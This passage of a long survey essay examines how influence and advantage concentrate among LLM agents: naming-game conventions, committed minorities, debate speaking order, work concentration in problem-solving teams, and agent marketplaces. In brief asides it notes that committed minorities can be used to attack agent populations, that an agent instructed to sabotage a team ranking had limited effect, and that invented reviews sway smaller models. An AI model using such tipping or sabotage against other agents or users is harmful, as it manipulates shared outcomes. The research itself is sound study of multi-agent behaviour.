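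A label therefore grows if its share times its assertion strength is above average. The three Gemma 4 models, from largest to smallest, have strengths of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If their labels start with equal shares, the largest model's label initially gains about 4 percentage points per unit of time, the middle model's gains between 1 and 2, and the smallest model's loses about 6.

Because the share appears twice in the equation, a label that is already common grows faster. The shares move in the same direction as in an urn with a reinforcement exponent of 2, with assertion strength in place of attractiveness. In such an urn, a label with an early lead can beat a more attractive rival.

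The equation also gives the size of the lead that a weaker model would need. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. Suppose a group contains only the largest and smallest Gemma 4 models, and the smallest model's label starts with a share *s*. That label grows if 2.52 × *s* is greater than 3.44 × (1 − *s*), which means that

*s* > 3.44/(3.44 + 2.52) ≈ 0.58.

The weaker model's label should therefore win if it starts with more than about 58% of the group, or at least 14 of 24 agents. A small early lead can offset the gap in capability between these two models. The same calculation for the largest and smallest models gives a threshold of 79% in the Qwen 2.5 family and 93% in the Qwen 3.5 family, where the smallest model's label would need to start with 23 of the 24 agents.

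The threshold is approximate, since chance can decide the outcome when a group starts close to it. It is also untested, because Minegishi and colleagues started every trial with equal numbers of each model.

The equation always gives a label the strength of the model it came from, even after agents running other models start sending it. The researchers found that this misdescribes many of the trials the smallest model won, where larger models had picked up its label and reinforced it. When they changed the equation to use the strength of whichever agents were sending a label, it fitted those trials better but no longer predicted which label would win. They also estimated the strengths from the same trials the equation was meant to explain, so the good fit shows that the account is consistent but doesn't show that it can predict new results.

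### Size, capability and equal turns

In the Gemma and Qwen families, assertion strength rises with model size. In the other families, Minegishi and colleagues found no clear difference in assertion strength between the large and medium models. Assertion strength also doesn't correspond to capability across families. The table compares it with the developers' reported scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

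| Model | Assertion strength | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.44 | 85.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.19 | 82.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.52 | 69.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 2.91 | 86.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 1.55 | 85.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.22 | 82.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.01 | 69.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.92 | 63.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 56.3% |

Qwen 2.5 32B scores about 18 points lower than Qwen 3.5 122B but has a slightly higher assertion strength. Qwen 3.5 9B scores well on the test but has the lowest assertion strength of all the models. In groups that mixed families, Qwen 2.5 32B won nearly as often as Gemma 4 31B, despite scoring 16 points lower. So the finding that stronger models win holds within a family, but a designer can't use it to predict which of two companies' models will win.

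Minegishi and colleagues suspect that the real cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt, which larger models are generally better at. In this game, that ability gives a model influence without making its label any better.

The experiment does not show cumulative advantage for agents. Labels spread more easily as they became popular, but the program chose speakers and listeners at random throughout, so an agent whose label was spreading did not get extra turns or listeners. Listeners also did not know who had sent a label, so no agent could build a reputation. If a platform showed popular agents to more readers, the larger model's advantage might grow, but so might the advantage of a weaker model that arrived first.

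All the labels were equally good, so no better label lost to the winner. Any agent could also meet any other, which is rarely true on a real platform. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) has since begun to study the game on structured networks.

### Agents that never change their answer

An agent can also steer a group without being more capable if it keeps repeating the same answer. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used the version of the game with points for matching. They started with groups that had already agreed on one of two names, then added agents that always gave the other name, regardless of what they heard. Once there were enough of these agents, known as a committed minority, the whole group switched to their name.

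The number of committed agents needed to overturn a name depended on the model and on the name. Groups starting from scratch usually preferred one of the two names, and overturning that name took more committed agents than overturning the other. In Llama 3 70B groups of 48, one committed agent (2% of the group) was enough to overturn the less favoured name. In Llama 2 70B groups, overturning the favoured name took a committed majority of 67%. Llama 3.1 70B groups dropped the less favoured name without any committed agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment that put the threshold for people at 25%.

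Without committed agents, these groups generally kept a favoured name indefinitely. It is therefore hard to tell from a stable agreement how easily a few committed agents could end it. *Indirect tipping* (2026) treats this weakness as a way to attack populations of AI agents.

Minegishi and colleagues see a committed agent as the extreme case of their result, because it isn't influenced by what it hears. Their models differed only in how much they were influenced. Both experiments suggest that resistance to others is a source of influence. A fixed rule is enough to produce this resistance, so it doesn't require a capable model. Role prompts likewise made weaker models central in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks.

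### Tasks with a right answer

In the naming game, agents have no reason to prefer one label to another. But when a question has a right answer, an agent that has it may be able to convince the others.

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents. Some groups discussed maths problems with two possible answers, and others discussed political statements. On the maths problems, each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem, which gave the agents different expertise. Over eight rounds, the agents messaged each other and reconsidered their answers. With all four models tested, wrong majorities switched to the right answer more often than right majorities switched to the wrong one.

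El and colleagues then estimated how strongly agents influenced their neighbours. They had told each agent whether each neighbour was friendly. Their estimates imply that a friendly neighbour with the right answer had 11% to 17% more influence than a friendly neighbour with the wrong answer, depending on the model. The advantage is modest but applies in every round.

An agent had this advantage only while its answer was correct, so no agent could build up lasting influence this way. The comparison does not show whether stronger models have more influence when their answer is wrong. On the political statements, which had no correct answer, groups running three of the four models drifted toward the political right.

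Free discussion doesn't always give the best-informed agent more influence. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents exercises such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht. In one version, only one agent had the expert information. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 56% more error than the expert's own. The team's error was still 59% higher when the researchers told it who the expert was, so failing to recognise the expert was not the main problem. The other agents tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Larger teams did worse relative to their expert.

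Compromise may explain why the expert had so little influence here while the larger model usually won the naming game. A team can compromise on a ranking by moving a heater from seventh place to eighth, but agents can't compromise between the names "fmhja" and "hdsad". Compromise also limited the damage when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking, whereas a single committed agent could overturn a name in the groups studied by Ashery and colleagues.

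Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of different models questions from five standard tests. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they would have achieved by following the best agent on each question, which was not always the same agent. On four of the tests, the teams came within two percentage points of their best member's score, so the strongest model neither lost nor gained much by joining a team. On the fifth, a maths test, the teams were about ten points behind their best member.

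In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), the same first author and a different group of colleagues got better results from teams that had learned how to organise their discussions. The teams combined o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and averaged 66.7% on five maths and physics tests, compared with 48.8% for their strongest member. Always picking the best of the three models' separate answers would have scored only 59.0%, so the discussions produced some correct answers that no member had found alone. No single model steered the group on one problem that all three had first answered wrongly. o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result.

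A team improved more over its best member on tests where correct reasoning was easier to recognise. To measure how recognisable it was, the researchers showed ten other models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often they picked the right one. Across eight tests, the rank correlation between this score and the team's improvement was 0.90. The researchers suggest that when correct reasoning is hard to recognise, plausible errors can displace it.

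Results from a second team of models fit this explanation. On three tests of knowledge and logic, the team produced at least one correct solution for 87.9% of the problems but chose a correct final answer for only 72.8%. The researchers also had the same three models hold an ordinary debate about a chemistry problem. GPT-4.1 started with the right answer and the other two with wrong ones, but all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer.

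## How work concentrates inside problem-solving teams

When agents solve a problem together, each must decide which of the others' ideas to work on next. If agents prefer ideas that have already received a lot of work, a few ideas, and the agents working on them, may come to dominate the team. In 2026, researchers looked for this effect in teams of 8 to 512 agents and logged more than 1.5 million coordination events in about 98,000 runs.

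In the main experiment, every agent ran GPT-4o mini with the same basic prompt. The roughly 400 tasks came from four benchmarks and included answering questions, repairing software and planning. Larger teams got more tasks so that there was enough work for every agent. The researchers compared seven communication layouts, including a chain, a star with one agent at the centre, and a fully connected network. In another, agents consulted peers with a high reputation, so the design itself supplied some of the feedback. Each run lasted 20 steps, and agents remembered nothing from earlier runs.

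### Claims, cascades and merges

The researchers followed claims, pieces of reasoning such as a proposed solution or a criticism. Suppose a team is looking for a bug in a calendar program, and agent A claims that the program misreads dates. Agent B delegates part of the problem by asking agent C to check the code that reads dates, and C finds nothing wrong with it. Agent D contradicts A's claim and blames the time zones, which opens a second branch. Agent E then merges the branches into a new claim that the program reads the dates correctly but converts them to the wrong time zone.

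An agent's claim and everything that follows from it form a cascade. Agents open new branches when they delegate work or contradict a claim, and extend an existing branch when they revise one. They can also merge several branches into a single claim.

### A weak preference for busy claims

The researchers modelled how agents choose what to work on with the same rule they used for the urns. An agent picks a claim next with a probability proportional to *x*ᵇ, where *x* is the number of earlier events that built on the claim or disputed it, and *b* is the reinforcement exponent. To estimate *b*, they divided how often agents picked claims with a given amount of activity by how often agents would have picked them if activity made no difference. When this ratio is plotted against activity on logarithmic scales, the slope is *b*.

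Across all conditions, *b* was 0.16 for GPT-4o mini. In repeat experiments, it was 0.15 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.13 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.07 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *b* was higher in larger teams, and higher in star and fully connected layouts than in chains.

These values are far below 1. At 0.16, a claim with 100 past events is only about twice as likely to be picked as a claim with one. Under proportional feedback, it would be 100 times as likely. When new claims keep arriving, an exponent this low still gives older claims an advantage, but no claim can keep a fixed share of the activity. Since the exponent is also below 1/2, theory predicts that different claims will keep taking the lead.

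Cascade sizes were extremely uneven, with the largest containing 1,320 events. The researchers attribute this to preferential attachment between claims, but an exponent of 0.16 seems too low to explain it. The unevenness more likely arises because a cascade grows whenever an agent picks any claim in it. Even if agents picked claims at random, a cascade with 50 claims would be 50 times as likely to grow as one with a single claim. Whole cascades can therefore behave much like colours in a Pólya urn, even though agents barely prefer busy claims.

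Even the small exponent may overstate the feedback, because identical agents can still produce claims of different quality, and the better claims may attract more work on their merits.

### The busiest agents

Work became more concentrated as teams grew. The table shows the share of the work done by the busiest 10% of agents. Its last column shows the effective number of contributors as a percentage of team size. The effective number is lower when a few agents do much of the work.

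| Agents in the team | Share of the busiest 10% | Gini coefficient | Effective contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 | 81% |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 | 73% |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 | 64% |

In the most unequal results, which count only active agents, the busiest 10% did about 34% of the work, 24 percentage points more than an equal share.

An equal share is also a poor baseline, because chance alone makes some agents busier than others. If a large team performs ten actions per agent on average, and each action falls to a random agent, the busiest 10% of agents would perform about 16% of the actions. With an average of only two actions per agent, that share rises to about 24%. Some of the measured gap could therefore arise without any feedback.

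The exponent predicted concentration well. Across combinations of layout and task, its correlation with the share of the busiest 10% of agents was 0.97. But the layout can affect both the exponent and that share. In a star, for example, the central agent sees more claims than any other agent and has more chances to respond.

The layout can't fully explain the concentration, because the busiest 10% of agents did 32% of the work both in the star and in the fully connected network, where no agent has a better position. They did only 17% in the chain. In the fully connected network, feedback may have amplified early luck. The agents' labels might also matter, since De Marzo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured certain names. Shuffling the labels during a run would test whether they do.

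### Too many branches

In large cascades, agents opened branches faster than they merged them. Short cascades in small teams had 0.21 merges per expansion event, while the largest cascades in 512-agent teams had only 0.07. A new branch gives other agents more to dispute and delegate, whereas a merge leaves them fewer branches to work on.

Teams did best at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the most intense runs failed, compared with about 52% of all GPT-4o mini runs. Heavy activity may have caused some of the extra failures, but hard problems probably also lead to more disagreement and failures. The failed intense runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones, which fits both explanations.

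To test whether a lack of merging was to blame, the researchers forced agents to merge when a cascade had branched too much. Their method, deficit-triggered integration, calculates a deficit for each cascade:

*deficit* = *a* × *t*ᶜ − *M*.

Here *t* is the number of events since the last forced merge, and *M* is the number of merges in that period, restarting at 1 after each forced merge. The constants *a* and *c* come from ordinary runs and describe how quickly the need for merging grows. When the deficit passes a threshold, the system combines the latest claims from all open branches into one and sends the result to the team. The threshold is one standard deviation above the average deficit at the end of an ordinary cascade.

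The success rate rose by about 2% for question answering in a chain and by about 12% for planning in densely connected teams. These are relative gains, so a 12% improvement would raise a success rate of 48% to about 54%. The busiest agents' share of the work also fell. By contrast, merging at fixed intervals ended cascades too early.

This is good evidence that more merging helps, but weaker evidence that concentration was harmful, because the method makes extra calls to the model and gives every agent a fresh summary. Either change could improve the answers even if the same agents remained busiest.

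### Busy agents and leaders

The researchers call the busiest agents "intellectual elites", but all the agents ran the same model, so the busiest were no more capable than the others. Their lead came from their position, luck or the claims they happened to work on. The busiest agents also do not necessarily have the most influence on the answer. An agent that raises ten objections that nobody accepts does more work than one whose single claim becomes the team's answer, but has less influence.

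Receiving many messages may be a better sign of influence. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which tests teams whose members hold different pieces of information, counts an agent as a leader if it receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. Teams with such a leader did not consistently do better, though the threshold is low enough that an agent might pass it by chance in a short run.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that leaders were rare when agents could organise themselves. The agents all ran Qwen3.8-27B and worked for up to 12 hours on problems such as speeding up software or writing formal proofs. They had no assigned roles and worked separately, but could post to a shared forum and read each other's posts.

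One agent gave most of the instructions to named teammates throughout the run in only five of 707 runs. All five involved small teams working on the same problem, locating the source of a groundwater contamination. In one of them, an agent reported a promising result, and eight minutes later a different agent began organising the search. The organiser wrote 31 of the team's 56 instructions to named teammates, and the others followed them. One agent spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting because the organiser had told it to hold back. The team finished fourth of ten teams of its size.

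Agents paid slightly more attention to a successful teammate, but they didn't simply defer to it. The forum automatically displayed an agent's best score so far on each of its posts, which could have made early success self-reinforcing. But the best scorer's posts received only 1.26 times an equal share of reads, and the worst scorers' posts received 0.85 times that share. On the two problems where Wang and colleagues measured agreement, the leading agent received 17.5% of the agreements and 17.5% of the rejections.

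Good solutions spread much faster than authority did. In one nine-agent team, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. An automatic scorer could check every solution, so agents had little need to consider a teammate's reputation. Teams without such a scorer may rely more on reputation.

Copying may also explain why very large teams did worse. On all four problems where Wang and colleagues ran teams of 100, the best of ten separate teams of ten beat a single team of 100, by 8% to 30%. The separate teams could not copy one another, so an early idea could not spread to all 100 agents. But running ten teams also gives ten chances at a good result. They also ran at most two teams of 100 per problem.

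Teams with a designated manager, which assigned all the work and relayed all communication between the other agents, did worse than self-organised teams on three problems. On the contamination problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the self-organised teams' average of 76.5. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for the manager.

### Who speaks first

Speaking order alone can give one agent more influence in a debate. When agents take turns, only the first speaker gives its initial answer without seeing any others. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested this with ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions. Each team had one stronger agent and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the team's answer.

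To measure influence, the researchers had each model answer alone, then looked at questions where the two models disagreed and the team chose one of their answers. The team chose the stronger agent's answer in 79.8% of these cases when that agent spoke first, but in only 58.8% when it spoke last. Speaking order had a much smaller effect on team accuracy, which was 68.8% when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

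Capability partly made up for a bad position in the order. The two models' accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points. For each additional 10 points of difference, the effect of order on influence shrank by about 4 points.

The first-speaker effect may partly be a majority effect. A strong agent that speaks last has already seen answers from two copies of the same weaker model, and the second copy has seen the first one's answer. The strong agent may be deferring to two agents that agree rather than to the first speaker. Placing the strong agent between the two weaker ones would help separate these effects.

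Xu and colleagues also told the strong agent to be less agreeable when it spoke last, which raised its influence from 58.8% to 68.4% and the team's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.1%. When they told the weaker agents to be more agreeable as well, the strong agent's influence rose to 71.4%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. Suppressing the weaker agents can therefore lose useful information, since even without these instructions the teams did better than the strong model working alone, which scored 62.3%.

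The last position can also have the advantage. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied debates in which all agents answered independently before reading one another's answers in a list. Answers near the end of the list had more influence. Placing the correct ones last improved accuracy by up to about 22%, though by only 3% to 4% for GPT-4o mini.

The two findings are compatible because an agent that speaks first can shape the others' answers before they form them, while being last in a list matters after everyone has answered.

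Because a designer doesn't normally know which answers are correct, Zhang and colleagues also tried placing the answer with the most agreement last. This raised accuracy on logic puzzles by 8.8% for a small Qwen model and by 2.0% for GPT-4o mini. But it creates cumulative advantage, because the most popular answer gets the most influential position. If most agents share a mistake, this rule makes the mistake harder to correct.

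An early advantage can fade as a debate goes on. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested every speaking order for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. The opening rounds leaned right when the Republican spoke first and left when the Democrat did, but by the closing remarks attitudes were about the same whatever the order. In the debates on multiple-choice questions, however, the order still affected the outcome after four rounds.

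Speaking first can also be a disadvantage. In *CalBench* (2026), agents schedule meetings while trying not to reveal too much about their calendars. First speakers scored 4.71 on a measure of excess privacy loss, compared with 3.78 for later speakers, and their schedules were no better or worse than those of later speakers.

### From one task to the next

The experiment on claims could not test whether the same agents keep their lead in later tasks, because agents lost their memories after every run.

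Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found that roles can be fluid or stable depending on how a team assigns work. In one setup, agents spoke in a fixed order, saw what earlier agents had produced and chose their own roles. They invented new roles for each task. Across ten tasks, 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 115 different roles. But different role names can describe similar work, and an agent that always speaks first may keep its influence even when its role name changes.

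In another setup, agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks that matched their skills. Their roles became stable, with an index of role stability of 0.75 in teams of four and 0.91 in teams of 64. Cumulative advantage would produce this pattern, since agents with a record of one kind of work get more of it. The agents specialised, but none gained authority over the rest.

Dochkina also removed the hub agent from teams of 32. Quality recovered within one iteration, as it did after the removal of a random agent. The teams had depended on the hub while it was there, but other agents could quickly take over the hub's work.

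## First offers, reputation and wealth in agent markets

Agents in a market compete for customers, and one sale can make the next easier to win. A customer's agent may accept the first offer that arrives, which favours fast sellers. Completed jobs build a reputation, which brings in more jobs. Earnings can also pay for more capacity, such as a stronger model or extra copies of the agent.

### Taking the first offer

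*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents represent both customers and businesses. The businesses are fictional Mexican restaurants and contractors. Each customer's agent is instructed to meet all of the customer's requirements, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, at the lowest price. It searches a directory, messages some businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The smaller markets have 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones have 100 and 300.

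One test varied the order of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3 4B, a small model, chose the last position most often, 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

A separate test varied the order in which businesses sent their offers. Every model favoured the first offer, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold. The smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, which took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The larger ratios are fragile because the third offer's share is close to zero, where a difference as small as 3% instead of 6% doubles the ratio. But GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions,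 which is hard to reconcile with careful comparison however the advantage is measured.

The same models ignore the order of a list but not the order of replies. A list arrives all at once, whereas offers arrive one by one, so an agent can stop before it has seen them all. Bansal and colleagues think the agents accept the first offer that is good enough, which can be sensible when an agent doesn't know whether another will come. The test doesn't show how much better a later offer would have to be for an agent to wait for it.

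Some evidence suggests that accepting the first offer leaves customers worse off. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with a long list contact more unsuitable businesses, whose poor offers then arrive early. But most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many the search returned, so long lists may also have led them to contact the wrong ones.

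Replying first gives a business an advantage within one transaction. Suppose customers accept the first of three offers 80% of the time, the second 15% and the third 5%. If three equally good businesses reply in random order, each still gets a third of the sales. If one of them is always the fastest, it gets 80%. The advantage can therefore become cumulative only if the same agents are fastest every time. Even then, the 80% share won't grow unless winning makes an agent faster, for example because the revenue pays for better hardware. Winning might also slow an agent down if orders pile up. Magentic Marketplace can't show which happens, because its agents did not learn from earlier sales and its businesses did not change.

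### Whether newer models wait

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and repeated each choice with the order swapped. Only five models, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, picked the first-listed hotel almost regardless of what it offered, 88% to 100% of the time. Newer and larger models such as GPT-5.4 responded to price and quality. These results agree with the list test in *Magentic Marketplace*, but the models in *PriceBench* saw all the hotels at once, so they never had to decide whether to wait for another offer.

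Training can teach an agent to compare its options before it commits to one. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent faced three buyers whose opening bids lay between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, it immediately pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never found out that another buyer had a budget of $40.11. After reinforcement learning, it quoted $34.99 to every buyer and compared their reactions before settling on one. The untrained agent read too much into a small difference between bids. This differs from favouring the fastest buyer, but the remedy for both is to compare buyers before choosing one.

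An agent that makes the first offer may also influence the price of trades it doesn't win. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports on markets where agents post offers to buy and sell. The first offer pulled later ones towards it, even those from agents on the other side of the market, who had no need to match or beat it.

None of these three experiments repeats the test of reply order, so it is unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 would still take the first offer. A platform could make this matter less by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them together. Most of the models in PriceBench would then probably compare them.

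### Reputations, earned and unearned

A seller can have a reputation before its first job, because models learn about well-known brands in training. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models recommending products favoured real brands over fictional ones with identical specifications. In PriceBench, 11 of the 23 models that responded to the hotels' features preferred all five big chains to an otherwise similar independent hotel. The number fell to seven when Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood.

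Newcomers can overcome this kind of advantage, sometimes without offering a better product. In *Incumbent Advantage*, adding claims of clinical trials or customer testimonials to the fictional brand's description ended the real brand's advantage 50% to 73% of the time, even though the product stayed the same. In Magentic Marketplace, invented awards and reviews had little effect on GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they won extra sales from smaller models. If agents rely on such claims, dishonest newcomers benefit along with honest ones, whereas a record of completed jobs is harder to fake.

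*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market of 25 agents, five on each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano and GLM 4.7 Flash. All start with the same amount of money and no reputation. In each round, every agent receives tasks, such as editing a document or querying a database, and must hire another agent to do them. Interested agents submit sealed bids with a price and a plan, so replying quickly brings no advantage. The hiring agent compares the bids and the bidders' track records, then chooses a bidder.

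After inspecting the work, the hiring agent pays between half and all of the winning bid. The market adds the fraction paid to both agents' records, which others can see. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which agents did their own tasks.

| | Market | Agents do their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average final wealth | $166.0 | $50.5 |
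| Average quality of work (0 to 1) | 0.545 | 0.459 |
| Gini coefficient of contracts | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The market made agents richer and work more concentrated, but it made wealth less concentrated. One likely reason for the effect on wealth is that every agent received tasks to hand out and kept what was left of the reward after paying for the work, so even an agent that never won a contract had some income. Few real markets would guarantee this income, so the low wealth inequality may not carry over to them.

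Over 24 rounds, the Gini coefficient of trade volume rose from about 0.30 to 0.40. The three main runs had 1,957 contracts in total, or about 650 each. If each run's contracts had been spread at random among 25 agents, the coefficient would have been only about 0.11, so some agents won more work than luck would explain. Part of the rise may come from the accounting, because removed agents stay in the statistics after they stop working and new copies start with no contracts.

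Concentration looks milder on other measures. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of all squared shares, rose sharply at first and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues also counted more than 300 pairs of agents that had traded with each other by the end. With only about 27 contracts per round, this count must be cumulative, so it could not have fallen. It also does not rule out concentration, because an agent can win most of the jobs while working for many different customers.

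Agents with better reputations ended up richer, with a correlation of 0.44 to 0.50. But an agent's reputation is the average fraction of its bids that customers paid, so it partly reflects receiving more money for the same work. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that reputation won agents jobs.

The disputes give better evidence of feedback. Customers withheld more than 5% of the price in 14% of contracts where the work was good enough. The agents they underpaid had somewhat worse reputations than those they paid fairly. A poor record may make a customer judge adequate work more harshly, and the reduced payment then makes the record worse. The effect was small, but it can occur even if the agent does nothing wrong after its first few jobs. New agents face a related problem because their records start with an average payment of zero instead of a neutral score.

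### Copying the richest

Liu and colleagues also changed the rules one at a time. When agents could see which model the others ran on, trade between different models fell from 86% to 67% of all trade. With five agents per model, random choice would give 83%, so agents had shown almost no preference before they could see the labels. This preference splits the market into groups rather than concentrating it around one leader. But it would favor the model with the most agents, since they would have the most customers running the same model.

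The replacement rule can create such a majority. When the market copies the richest agent, the original keeps its money, and the copy gets the same model and skills, along with its own tasks to hand out. This is cumulative advantage, because wealth leads to extra capacity, which can earn more wealth. The size of the lead doesn't matter, since an agent that is one cent ahead gets copied just as one that is $100 ahead does. In the urn models, only a very high reinforcement exponent would reward a small lead so strongly. If agents running one model were richest at three replacements in a row, and the removed agents all ran other models, the number of agents running that model would rise from 5 of the 25 to 8.

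The effect is weaker because the copy starts without its parent's reputation and with only the money the removed agent had left. Individual agents' wealth had also begun to diverge by round 6, about when the first replacement took place, so copying can't have caused the initial gaps. But if one model comes to dominate later, the rule may be responsible. The comparison version, where agents did their own tasks, kept the same rule, so it can't show how much the rule contributed.

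Replacing agents several times as fast was the only change that worsened every outcome Liu and colleagues tested. In a longer run of 48 rounds, disputes became more frequent after round 24, which the researchers attribute to the agents becoming too similar. The richest agent after six rounds may just have been lucky, so a designer who copies rich agents may not be spreading good strategies, and faster replacement leaves even less time to find out.

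### A strong competitor that arrives late

In Diagon, newcomers are copies of agents already in the market. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a different competitor arrives. Ten simulated users asked factual questions and chose which of several AI systems should answer. Each user came to prefer systems that had answered correctly, but occasionally tried another. Users did not see how popular a system was, so any advantage it had came from their own experience with it.

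In two simulations, six systems competed over 100 steps, with five questions in each step, and a seventh joined for the next 100. The seventh was Qwen3, the most accurate system, in one simulation and DeepSeek V3.2, which was about average, in the other. The table shows each system's accuracy score when tested alone and its share of questions in steps 101 to 200.

| System | Accuracy score | Share when Qwen3 is late | Share when DeepSeek is late |
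|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.4% | 4.2% |

Qwen3's share of questions was about 22 percentage points lower when it arrived late, partly because users needed time to discover it. A fairer comparison uses its first 100 steps in each simulation, when it received 51.6% of questions if it started with the others and 36.0% if it came late. The remaining gap of about 16 points suggests that users' existing preferences held it back. Kimi K2.5, the next most accurate system, benefited most, with a share nearly twice as high when Qwen3 came late.

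Even so, Qwen3 took first place after arriving late, so the earlier systems' head start could be overcome. DeepSeek did about equally well in both simulations. It also received more than twice as many questions as Llama 3.3, which had almost the same accuracy, even when Llama had entered first. With only ten users, a few lucky answers can shift a system's share a lot, so a gap of this size is weak evidence of a real difference between the two systems.

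On the index used for Diagon, where a system that received every question would score 10,000, concentration rose from 1,941 to 2,430 when Qwen3 joined and from 3,177 to 3,789 when DeepSeek joined. Kim and colleagues compare these markets with one where each system's share is proportional to its accuracy, and treat the difference as a sign of dominance. But a user who wants correct answers does best by always asking the most accurate system, rather than dividing questions in proportion to accuracy. The high concentration in the second simulation partly reflects users learning which system is best.

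### Stronger and weaker bargainers

A more capable agent can also earn more from each deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The researchers gave the seller the wholesale cost, but gave the buyer only the retail price and its own budget. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers got an average discount of 6.1%. Replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 raised the average discount to 17.4%.

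Sellers using three weaker models took in about 9.5% less than DeepSeek-R1 did, and 14% less in the worst case. Weaker buyers paid at most about 2% more, so the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the larger ones generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

These figures are for revenue, and the sellers' percentage losses in profit are larger. Suppose a product costs the seller $80 and a strong agent sells it for $100. If a weak agent gets 14% less, it sells the product for $86, and the profit drops from $20 to $6. A business could reinvest its profit, so even a modest difference in price can make it grow much more slowly.

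In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Employees represented by Opus closed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

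The employees rated deals by both models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic points out that people with weaker agents may not realise they are losing money. This weakens the feedback through reputation, since customers who see no difference have no reason to switch to the better agent. But it does not stop the feedback through wealth, because the stronger agent's user still keeps the extra money.

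### How small differences compound

Suppose agents A and B start with $100 each and reinvest everything they earn. A grows by 10% a round and B by 8%. After *n* rounds, the ratio of A's wealth to B's is

(1.10/1.08)ⁿ.

After 50 rounds, A has about $11,740 and B about $4,690, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. After 100 rounds the ratio is 6.3 to 1. If A and B instead set aside their earnings of $10 and $8 a round, they would have $600 and $500 after 50 rounds, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Most of the gap comes from reinvestment, not from A's higher earnings in any one round.

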